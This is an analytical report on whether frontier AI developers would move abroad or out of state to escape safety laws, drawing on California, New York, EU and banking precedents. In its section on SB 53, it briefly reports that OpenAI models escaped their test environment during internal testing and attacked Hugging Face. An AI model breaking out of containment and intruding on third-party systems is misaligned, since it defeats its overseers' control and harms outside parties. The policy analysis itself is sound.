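# Will frontier AI development relocate to escape safety regulation, and what prevents it

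## What would it mean for AI development to relocate?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The companies that develop these models sell them worldwide, and governments, including those of California, New York and the European Union, have begun to pass safety laws for them. Opponents often argue that strict rules will drive the leading developers to a country or state with laxer ones. The work would then continue out of the regulator's reach, and the place that wrote the rules would have lost an industry without becoming any safer.

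"The developers will leave" can describe several different events. A company can change its registered address by filing papers, but it can't move a data centre that way. A move that frees a company from one law may also make no difference under another.

### From training run to customer

Research staff design a frontier model, collect its data and try out ideas on small versions before the full training run. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a program feeds the model huge quantities of text, has it predict the next word or part of a word, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the predictions. This takes a great many specialised chips running together in data centres, often for several months. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. The California, New York and Illinois laws use compute as a threshold,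 covering models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

Creating the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars at the time of *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), and running a finished model cost vastly less, according to that paper. (The white paper argues for regulation, and its two dozen authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.) Training produces a set of files that are easy to copy and move, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on application. Within a week, according to the same paper, users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms.

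The developer then tests the model, trains it further and usually puts it to work inside the company, which is called internal deployment. Most developers sell access over the internet, through a chatbot or an interface that other companies' software can call. The data centre running the model receives the customer's question and sends back the answer, so the seller, the chips and the customer may be in three different countries. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

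### What can move

Larkfield is an invented AI developer incorporated in Delaware. Most of its researchers work in San Francisco, and it has a small office in Manhattan. It trains its models and keeps their weights in a data centre in Texas, and it sells to customers in a hundred countries. In this example, a foreign country called the haven has no frontier AI law.

Larkfield could move its legal seat to the haven and change nothing else. Companies have long done this. In the 1890s New Jersey attracted corporations with a permissive charter law and low fees, and Delaware copied it. Businesses took out charters in states where they had no factory and hardly any staff.

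Larkfield could also keep its charter and train its next model in the haven. It wouldn't have to ship its Texas chips if it could buy or rent others there. It could transfer its researchers, or open a laboratory in the haven and hire new ones. It could copy the weights to the haven, though they wouldn't strictly have moved until somebody deleted the original in Texas. It could also change where it sells, for instance by withdrawing its chatbot from the European Union.

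Relocation means moving an AI developer's legal seat, training or staff, and each can move without the others. Copying model weights or withdrawing from a market may accompany relocation but does not count as relocation.

Breaking completely with a government would be a much larger undertaking than escaping one of its rules, which only requires a company to move whatever ties it to that rule. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* concludes that a company that wants to end American leverage over it would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property abroad, because even renting from an American cloud provider would leave the government a means of enforcement.

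### What ties a company to a rule

Lawmakers have four ties to choose from, and most real statutes use more than one.

A rule can bind the companies **incorporated** in a place, as corporate law does. Larkfield could escape such a rule in Delaware by re-registering in the haven, without moving any researchers. This is probably why none of the California, New York, Illinois or EU laws relies on incorporation alone.

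A rule can apply to anyone who **trains** a model in a particular jurisdiction. A licence requirement for large training runs would be one example, and Larkfield could avoid it by doing its next run elsewhere.

A rule can bind whoever **does business** in a place, through offices, employees or equipment. Employment law generally works this way, and the EU's AI Act has a version of it in its duties for organisations that are located in the Union and use AI systems. To escape such a rule, Larkfield would have to close its offices there and move or dismiss their staff.

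Finally, a rule can apply wherever someone **sells or uses** the model. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". In the text hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it also covers foreign providers of AI systems whose output people use in the Union. Wherever Larkfield puts its address, data centre and staff, it can avoid the rule only by giving up European customers.

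| Larkfield's move | Rule tied to incorporation | Rule tied to training | Rule tied to doing business | Rule tied to sale or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-registers in the haven | Escapes | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Trains its next model there | Bound | Escapes for that model | Bound | Bound |
| Moves staff and offices there | Bound | Bound | Escapes, if no other operations stay behind | Bound |
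| Sends a copy of the weights there | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Stops selling in the strict place | Bound | Bound | Bound | Escapes, if nobody there uses the model |

In practice, escape is harder than the table suggests, because a state's law can cover models deployed there as well as those developed there. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", and deploying a model means, roughly, making it available to somebody outside the company. If Larkfield moved its charter, training and staff to the haven but kept selling to one bank in Manhattan, the model would still fall under the Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly the same formula for its registration duty. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison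 of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that California's law, SB 53, has no explicit territorial limit. It is unclear how far outside the state a court would let California apply it, but moving Larkfield's researchers from San Francisco to Nevada would not obviously change whether the company is covered.

However, these laws leave an important gap. The New York law applies to individual models. If Larkfield trained a model in the haven, ran it only there and never offered it to anyone in New York, the Act would not cover that model, even though it requires developers to assess the risks of internal deployment for the models it does cover. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The clause about output might cover some of what such a model produces,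 but a developer could still do a great deal of work under that exclusion.

To prevent relocation, Anderljung and colleagues mainly suggest regulating which models people in a jurisdiction can use. They reason that customers are unlikely to emigrate to use a different chatbot, and that companies want their business. But they also argue that licensing deployment may be inadequate for the most dangerous models. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies use models internally and may build one that they never intend to sell, using it to develop other products. For these cases they propose licensing development as well. Regulators therefore face a trade-off. Rules on sales are hard to escape but may take effect too late. Rules on training would apply early enough, but Larkfield could avoid them by training in the haven.

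### Arbitrage, displacement and leakage

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging one's affairs so that a laxer jurisdiction's rules apply instead of a stricter one's. Relocation is one way to do it, and re-registering in the haven is perhaps the purest example, since only the applicable law changes. Companies can also respond to a rule without crossing a border. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists some of the usual responses: shifting functions to another organisation, passing risk to customers, and replacing a regulated practice with a similar but less visible one. The paper describes this as a general pattern and does not measure it. Lawmakers anticipate some of these responses. New York's heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counted across all companies under common control, so Larkfield couldn't get below the threshold by splitting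 into subsidiaries.

Displacement occurs when activity shifts to rivals under laxer rules, even though no regulated company moves. Larkfield stays in San Francisco, complies, and releases its model four months late, and a competitor in the haven gains the customers and investment. In American political debate, the competitor is nearly always Chinese. An essay in Lawfare calls the idea that domestic regulation creates drag a fallacy, and traces it to a belief in Washington that China can't or won't regulate its own AI industry. Displacement is hard to observe because rivals also catch up for reasons unrelated to regulation, and only the gains that regulation caused should count. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues estimated that others commonly reproduced or improved on a newly announced result within one or two years.

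Leakage puts the two together. It is the share of a rule's intended effect that relocation and displacement undo:

leakage = (effect undone by relocation + effect undone by displacement) ÷ intended effect

Say a country expects ten frontier training runs a year and requires outside testing for all of them. Larkfield moves two of its runs to the haven, and a rival there starts one it would not otherwise have started. The haven has gained three runs, against the ten the rule was meant to cover, so leakage is 30 per cent and the rule still achieves most of its purpose. But this count treats all runs as equally dangerous. If Larkfield used to test its models voluntarily and stops once it is in the haven, each run that leaves may add more danger than testing one more run at home removes. Leakage measured by danger can then exceed 100 per cent, in which case the country would have been safer without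 the rule.

Relocation by companies is different from a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules one after another as they compete to attract or keep business. Many people see the contest between New Jersey and Delaware over corporate law as the original case, though others think it improved the law. A race can start with little actual relocation, since a legislature that fears a departure can weaken a bill before any company moves. But the threat of departure has to be credible, and governments have to care more about the company than about voters who want the protection.

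### Rules that spread

Strict rules can also spread beyond the places that adopt them. One way this happens is that businesses follow Californian or EU rules where no law obliges them to, typically because one product for every market is simpler than several. Scholars call this the "California effect" or the "Brussels effect", and the conditions for it are fairly demanding.

The other route is through legislatures, and frontier AI already provides an example. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, with amendments that brought it close to the Californian text. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, consider this convergence more significant than the remaining differences. In June 2026 the Illinois legislature sent the governor a third law based on the same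 template. It is stricter than the other two, requiring an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three together as a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and notes that the states were doing this while the federal government opposed state regulation. An unrelated Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would as introduced have let a developer meet its conditions for liability protection by agreeing to be bound by EU safety requirements.

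The spread of these laws doesn't look like a race to the bottom, but they are light rules that mostly require developers to publish their safety procedures and report incidents. The maximum penalty in New York and Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. Hardly anyone would move a laboratory to avoid rules this light, so we can infer little from their spread about what would happen to a law that could delay or forbid a training run.

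### The claim at its strongest

The weak version of the claim is that some developers would move something. That is surely true of some rule or other, and not very interesting. A version worth testing runs like this:

1. A strict rule in one jurisdiction puts costs or delays on frontier AI work that competitors elsewhere do not bear.
2. Enough of the work can move, or enough rivals can take it up, that the most capable models come to be built under laxer rules.
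3. The worst dangers of such models cross borders, wherever the developer trained them.
4. Developers under the laxer rules take less care, and the strict jurisdiction knows less about them and has less power over them than before.
5. Therefore the strict rule leaves the people it was meant to protect less safe than a milder rule, or none, would have done.

Premise 2 can hold without anyone shipping chips abroad. It holds if only the next training run or the best researchers leave, or if everyone stays and loses to a rival. People who support regulation can also take the argument seriously. Anderljung and colleagues, who want mandatory standards and possibly licences, concede that a regime for frontier AI "could prove counterproductive" if it gave companies a reason to move to places with less onerous rules. They list this among their uncertainties and offer no evidence on how likely it is.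 Companies have pressed the argument in their own interest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critical account, cites OpenAI's warnings about regulatory arbitrage and industry testimony about a brain drain.

Premise 3 seems sound, because the harms that the American state laws define as catastrophic include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control, all of which can cross borders. Premise 1 is a question of degree. Most of the dispute is therefore about premises 2 and 4, and premise 4 gets less attention than it should. If Larkfield leaves for the haven but still wants customers in New York and Europe, the strict jurisdictions keep some power over it, at least for the models it sells there. The conclusion holds only if leakage exceeds 100 per cent. Leakage of 30 per cent would be a reason to change the rule, and perhaps to find allies for it, but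 not to drop it.

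## Have AI developers moved, or threatened to move, because of rules?

No frontier developer is known to have moved its legal seat, training or staff to another country to escape a safety rule. OpenAI has talked about leaving more than once, and several large companies have temporarily kept products out of Europe. The closest case to a real departure was in 2016, when a company moved its self-driving cars to another US state.

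### Uber goes to Arizona

Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on 14 December 2016 without the permit California required for testing autonomous vehicles. The permit cost $150, and holders had to report crashes and each time a human driver took over. Uber refused to apply, arguing that its cars weren't legally autonomous because somebody was behind the wheel. A week later the state's motor vehicle department revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber loaded its cars onto trucks bound for Arizona. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them and mocked California's bureaucracy.

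Uber moved only its tests and kept its headquarters in San Francisco. Within three months it obtained the Californian permit after all and put some cars back on the city's streets, though a larger test programme stayed in Arizona.

On 18 March 2018, one of the Arizona cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the probable cause was that the safety operator wasn't paying attention and had been looking at a phone. It also faulted Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Arizona operation in May.

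People who worry about regulatory arbitrage cite Uber's move to a laxer state and the death that followed, but the case is weak evidence that such moves are dangerous. It is a single crash, and the Californian permit might not have prevented it, since the permit was largely a reporting duty and Uber had been testing in San Francisco under it. The case is better evidence that companies' willingness to move depends on how easy moving is. Uber left over a $150 permit because leaving was easy: the cars fitted on trucks, Arizona is a day's drive away, and nobody needed a visa. None of that would hold for a developer that wanted to take a frontier training programme abroad.

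### Threats and delays in Europe

In May 2023 the European Parliament was finishing its draft of the AI Act, which included new duties for companies that build large general-purpose models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London on 24 May that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Reuters headlined its report "OpenAI May Leave the EU if Regulations Bite". Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that the rules were not negotiable. On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

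OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September, and in July 2025 it agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The EU kept duties for such models in the Act it adopted in 2024. It's hard to say whether the threat softened those duties, because OpenAI was also lobbying in the ordinary way. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed EU officials in 2022 not to class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and the Parliament's text did not do so.

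*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the Reuters story as an instance of companies using the AI race to argue against oversight. This reads too much into the story, since Altman was talking about whether OpenAI could meet the requirements. His remark is weak evidence for anything else, too, because it was easy to make and almost as easy to withdraw. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so "leaving" could only have meant cutting off European customers, not relocating.

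Companies do withhold products from places whose rules they dislike or can't yet meet, and there the record is much fuller.

| Product | Where and when the company withheld it | Rule at issue | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Italy, from 31 March 2023 | An order from the data protection authority | OpenAI added privacy notices and controls and restored the service on 28 April |
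| Meta AI, an assistant | EU, from June 2024 | A request by the Irish data protection regulator not to train on users' posts | Meta launched a reduced version in March 2025 |
| Multimodal Llama models (Meta), which handle images as well as text | EU, from July 2024 | What Meta called an unpredictable regulatory environment | Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded EU-based companies and individuals from these models |
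| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | EU, from June 2024 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law | Apple launched it there in spring 2025, about five months after the United States |

None of these rules was a safety rule for frontier AI, and none of the companies moved a laboratory over them. In the two cases that involved a data protection authority, the companies made some of the changes the regulator wanted and eventually released their products, so the delay looks more like slow compliance than escape. Companies can also use delays to put pressure on regulators. In September 2025 Apple cited features it was withholding from Europeans when it asked the European Commission to repeal the Digital Markets Act.

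Whether withholding a model from Europe makes Europeans safer depends on where the danger comes from. If the risk lies in how people there would use the model, withholding it protects them, and the rule has worked. But withholding it protects them very little if the model helps someone in another country attack European computers.

### California's first attempt

The warnings about SB 1047 were more serious because much of the industry works in California. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The attorney general could have sued developers whose models caused catastrophic harm.

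Investors and start-up founders warned for months that the bill would drive AI companies out of the state. On 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California in search of opportunity. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had paused talks about more office space in San Francisco because of regulatory uncertainty.

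Wiener replied that the argument made no sense because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. That is a good answer to a threat to move the head office, but a less complete one to Kwon's prediction that talented people would leave. Founders might well move somewhere that feels friendlier even if the bill would still apply to them. However, Kwon did not estimate how many people would leave, and by the end of the year OpenAI had leased another large building in San Francisco.

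By then the bill had failed. In mid-August, before Kwon's letter, Wiener had accepted amendments that removed criminal penalties and a proposed new regulator, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Many of these followed suggestions from Anthropic. The legislature passed the weakened bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, saying that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

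This makes SB 1047 hard to classify. No developer left, but that doesn't show the warnings were bluff, because a company whose threat succeeds gets what it wanted and stays. If fear of losing those 32 companies tipped Newsom towards a veto, the warnings worked, but he never said so and had other reasons available. Comparing threats with departures would wrongly count successful threats as empty, and would leave out private warnings that kept a bill from being introduced at all.

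### Two cases from 2025

In Britain, the government proposed changing copyright law to let developers train on protected work unless the owner had opted out. In a consultation response published in April 2025, OpenAI argued that opt-outs had proved hard to operate in the EU. It asked for a broad exception without one, which it presented as Britain's chance to become the AI capital of Europe. This was closer to an inducement than a threat, but the two are hard to separate, because a company that offers investment on a condition can also take it elsewhere. Under heavy pressure from musicians and writers, ministers later stopped calling the opt-out their preferred option, and they did not adopt OpenAI's alternative. OpenAI still signed an agreement with the government in July to expand its London office and explore investment in data centres, though such agreements commit a company to fairly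 little.

A lawsuit from the same year shows more about copyright and location than the consultation does. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for training an image generator on its photographs. In June 2025, during the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Stability was out of reach of that claim without moving its headquarters or staff, whether or not it had chosen the training location for legal reasons.

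In the other case, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort. OpenAI had started as a non-profit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop under charity law. OpenAI denied having any plan to leave. On 28 October both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the results included a commitment that OpenAI would remain in the state. Altman said that OpenAI had told Bonta it would not threaten to leave if sued.

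A company with no public plans to leave still promised to stay, and the official who obtained the promise thought it worth announcing. Officials apparently take the possibility of departure seriously, even when nobody is openly threatening to leave.

### What followed SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also announced that leading experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" (Governor of California, 2024). Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report, as he explained in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. SB 53 required much less than SB 1047, and lobbying by the technology industry weakened it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The law that Newsom signed in September 2025 requires developers to publish safety procedures and report incidents, protects whistleblowers,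 and sets civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025).

Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI "did not endorse" it, according to Fortune (2025), and later accounts say OpenAI opposed it. Both companies stayed in San Francisco, which is unsurprising given how light the law is.

OpenAI then changed its position. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. On 21 August the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor such models for serious incidents and have stronger security throughout development. OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

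This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any tightening of the rules makes developers want to leave. But it is limited evidence, because OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure and had reason to look cooperative. A company can also be expected to propose rules it can accept, and OpenAI's proposal counted conduct as an incident only if it could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information.

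### The proposals of late 2026

The next proposals were much less comfortable for developers. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new rules, including some from the bill he had vetoed, such as its "kill switch" requirement (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Under the resulting plan, released on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

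Newsom's plan would let California order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Johnson (2026) in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would have 48 hours to report most safety incidents, instead of the current 15 days, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, Newsroom America (2026) reports.

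On 7 December Bonta and Senator Josh Becker went further with the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which CBS News says would set "speed limits". It would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may devote to recursive self-improvement, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but didn't name them. According to Data Governance Signal, developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and outsiders would verify the figures. Senators also introduced a package that day that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving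 AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

These are far better tests of the relocation claim than SB 53, because they could slow or stop AI development itself. No developer appears to have threatened to leave over Newsom's plan. The bills of 7 December are too recent for a lack of threats to count as evidence.

Some of the companies had asked for strong measures. Anthropic wrote to Newsom on 15 October that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. The order could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. OpenAI's letter of 20 October supported shutdown controls and safety auditors inside companies, but not court orders, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. A developer planning to relocate to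 escape any rule that covers training would be unlikely to propose one. But both letters came before the speed limits, and a company that supports court orders in rare emergencies may not support a cap that applies every quarter.

Bonta has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI spokesperson complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). OpenAI had earlier promised Bonta it would stay in California, and it did not publicly raise the possibility of leaving in response to the suit.

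Lobbying for a federal law that overrides California's AI rules is cheaper for companies than leaving the state. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's president helps fund a political spending group that wants federal law to displace state AI laws. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. If such a measure passed, developers could escape California's rules without moving. They may have made no threats to leave partly because they are confident, or at least hope, that they won't have to.

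A developer that wanted to leave could most easily move to another state, as Uber did. But a state that seems more lenient may not remain so. Texas, an obvious candidate, sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is seeking an order requiring OpenAI to get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models, which is more than SB 53 requires.

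## What happened when banks faced stricter rules in some countries than in others?

Banking is probably the best-studied case of an industry that works across borders under national rules. Regulators record where banks lend and how requirements change, so economists can measure leakage. Banks shifted lending to escape strict rules, but the best estimate for a single country puts leakage at about a third. Hardly any of the shift involved a bank moving its headquarters.

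### Capital requirements and the branch loophole

A bank funds its loans mostly with deposits and other borrowed money, and partly with money from its shareholders, which is its capital. When borrowers default, the shareholders bear the losses first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before its depositors are in danger. A capital requirement is the minimum capital a bank must have, as a percentage of its loans and other assets, with riskier assets counting for more. At a requirement of 10 per cent, £10 of capital supports £100 of ordinary business loans. If the regulator raises the requirement to 11 per cent, the same £10 supports only about £91, and the bank has to find more capital or lend less.

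A foreign bank can enter a country through a subsidiary or a branch. A subsidiary is a separate local company with its own capital, so the local regulator sets its capital requirement. A branch is legally just an office of the foreign bank and can't have a capital requirement in the same sense, so the regulator in the bank's home country sets one for the whole bank. This is true even though the branch and the subsidiary may be on the same London street and lend to the same firms. Capital rules therefore depend largely on where a company is incorporated, which is the tie to a country that Larkfield, the invented AI developer, could break most easily.

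### Did lending flow towards laxer rules?

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tested whether banks expand faster in countries with lighter rules. They used figures for 1996 to 2007 from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, on how much borrowers in 120 countries owed to banks from 26 countries, most of them rich. They combined these figures with three surveys of bank regulators, which had more than 300 questions on matters such as capital, supervisors' powers and the kinds of business banks may enter.

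The data contain about 14,000 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year, such as Swiss banks' lending to Chile in 2003. The regression estimates how much faster lending grew when rules were stricter in the lender's country or laxer in the borrower's. It adjusts for the wealth and population of both countries, the distance between them, whether they share a language, and the legal protection of creditors and owners. It also allows each country its own average growth rate, so that a country whose foreign borrowing always grows quickly doesn't distort the result.

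Lending between the average pair of countries grew by 2.89 per cent a year. Other things equal, lending to the country with the fewest restrictions on banks dealing in securities, selling insurance or investing in property grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than lending to the country with the most. Where a country's capital rules were stricter by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, lending to it grew 0.77 percentage points more slowly and its own banks' foreign lending grew 1.05 points faster.

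An extra 2.25 points is large compared with an average of 2.89. Lending that starts at 100 reaches about 133 after ten years at the average growth rate, and about 165 with the extra growth. But the 2.25 points is the gap between the two extremes of the sample, and most pairs of countries differ much less. The banks stayed where they were. Loans are recorded by the bank's nationality, so the data show American or German banks doing more business in laxer countries.

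It's harder to be sure that the rules caused the flows, because governments also change their rules in response to foreign money. Houston and colleagues tried to address this by predicting each country's rules from things that lending could not have caused, such as its latitude, its ethnic diversity and how long it had been independent. They got similar results. This test is not wholly convincing, since latitude is related to many other things lenders care about. A comparison of changes in countries' rules with later changes in their lending is more persuasive, and it also gave similar results.

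However, lax rules did not attract much lending on their own. When Houston and colleagues looked only at the recipient countries, a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditor rights was associated with about 6 points more annual growth in lending (assuming their "6%" means percentage points, like their other figures). Creditor rights are a lender's power to recover its money when a borrower goes bankrupt. In the same analysis, going all the way from the most to the least restrictive activity rules was associated with 2.61 points more growth. The 6-point figure is somewhat fragile, because countries seldom change their bankruptcy laws and the estimate must rest on the few that did.

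Splitting the sample gives a more robust result. Differences in regulation had a much stronger effect on lending when the recipient was a rich country, or one with strong creditor and property rights. Banks evidently valued a lenient regulator much more where the local courts would make borrowers repay.

Temesvary (2015), in *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows*, used records on individual banks to follow the most international American banks in 82 countries from 2003 to 2013. They were more likely to enter countries with laxer capital and disclosure rules than the United States, and more likely to leave those with more restrictions on bank activities. In countries with powerful supervisors, they lent less through local subsidiaries and more from the United States directly. A bank could thus keep its customers in a strict country and avoid much of the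 local regulation by changing which company made the loan.

### How much leaked in Britain

The flows between countries show that arbitrage happened, but they don't measure what share of a rule's effect it undid. The best evidence on that comes from Britain between 1998 and 2007. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, set a separate capital requirement for each bank, ranging from 8 to 23 per cent, and revised it periodically. These requirements applied to 48 British-owned banks and 56 foreign subsidiaries in the data, while another 173 foreign branches operated in Britain under their home countries' requirements, typically 8 per cent.

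Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used the confidential records of these requirements to see what each group did when the FSA tightened them. The FSA's reviews focused more on banks' management and reporting systems than on their loans, so it is unlikely that the FSA was simply reacting to lending that was about to change anyway.

When a bank's requirement rose by one percentage point, the growth of its lending to businesses fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year. Foreign branches increased their lending by about 3 per cent for each 1 per cent that the regulated banks cut in the industries those branches served. That response was strong, but it came from a small base. The average branch had £630 million of such loans, compared with £9.5 billion at the average regulated bank.

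Suppose the regulated banks have lent businesses a total of £100. On those averages, and allowing for the larger number of branches, the branches have lent about £11. The regulator raises capital requirements, and the regulated banks lend £6, or 6 per cent, less than they otherwise would. The branches increase their lending by three times that percentage, or 18 per cent, which is about £2. Total lending therefore falls by £4 instead of £6, so leakage is one third.

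Aiyar and colleagues regard this figure as a lower bound because British firms could also have borrowed from foreign banks with no office in Britain. They excluded mortgages and other household lending, so the figure applies only to business loans.

The replacement loans could have come from two places. Some foreign banking groups had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain and could move a loan from the subsidiary's books to the branch's, which is close to relocation, although nothing physical moves. Or an unrelated foreign bank could win the customer, which is displacement. A follow-up study, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* (Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues, 2014), separated the two by matching branches to their parent companies. Branches responded about twice as strongly when the tighter requirement fell on a subsidiary in their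 own group.

But the study had 96 unrelated branches, with average business lending of £582 million, and only 21 related branches, with an average of £1.16 billion. The unrelated branches therefore had more than twice as much lending in total, so these rivals probably supplied a large part of the replacement credit even though each reacted less. Aiyar and colleagues conclude that forcing every foreign group to choose between a branch and a subsidiary would not solve the problem. They found no sign that firms turned to the bond or share markets instead.

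Whether a leak of one third matters depends on what the rule is for. If the FSA wanted sturdier British banks, it succeeded, and it hardly mattered that a French bank's branch picked up some of the lending. If it wanted to slow a borrowing boom, every replacement loan worked against it. A leak likewise does less harm to an AI rule that protects a developer's own customers than to one meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

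### Rules on lenders and rules on loans

Capital rules bind the lender, so a bank under strict rules has a reason to do more of its business through companies elsewhere. This explains why Houston and colleagues found lending moving towards laxer countries. A bank that escapes the strict rules also has an advantage over banks that can't, including in their home country, which is why foreign lenders expanded in Britain when its rules tightened.

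A regulator can also restrict the loans themselves, for example by forbidding any mortgage worth more than 80 per cent of the house. Such a rule usually applies to everyone who lends in the country. In *Regulatory arbitrage in action*, Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2015) compared the effects of capital rules and loan restrictions across 37 countries from 2005 to 2014. After a country tightened capital rules, quarterly growth in borrowing from foreign banks by its firms and households rose by about 1.3 percentage points. They found no such increase after a country tightened its loan restrictions.

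They also found no leak from capital rules in countries where foreign banks operated mainly through subsidiaries. This supports the legal explanation, because a subsidiary must obey the local capital rule and so gains no advantage from it. The evidence is cruder than the British study's, since the data show only that a country tightened a rule, not by how much. A small leak from loan limits could have gone unnoticed. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the legal tie determines how much leaks.

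Regulators can close the branch loophole without changing the kind of rule if the branch's home country agrees to impose the same requirement. The Basel accords on bank capital arrange this for one temporary capital buffer.

### Takeovers and headquarters

Buying a foreign bank is a much larger commitment than moving a loan, and the evidence on takeovers can be read as less worrying. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Andrew Karolyi and Alvaro Taboada studied 916 cross-border bank takeovers between 1995 and 2012. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter capital rules, stronger supervision and more restrictions on activities, but they did not necessarily pick targets in the countries with the weakest regulation. Strict rules at home seem to have influenced these takeovers more than lax rules abroad.

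The share price of the bank being bought also rose more on the announcement when the buyer came from a stricter country. Karolyi and Taboada take this as a sign that such deals were mostly a search for profitable business, and that the target could benefit from having a better-supervised owner. This is plausible, and a company leaving strict rules is not necessarily planning something reckless. But share prices reflect what shareholders expect to gain, so they could also rise if a takeover let a bank take more risk at the expense of taxpayers who would have to rescue it.

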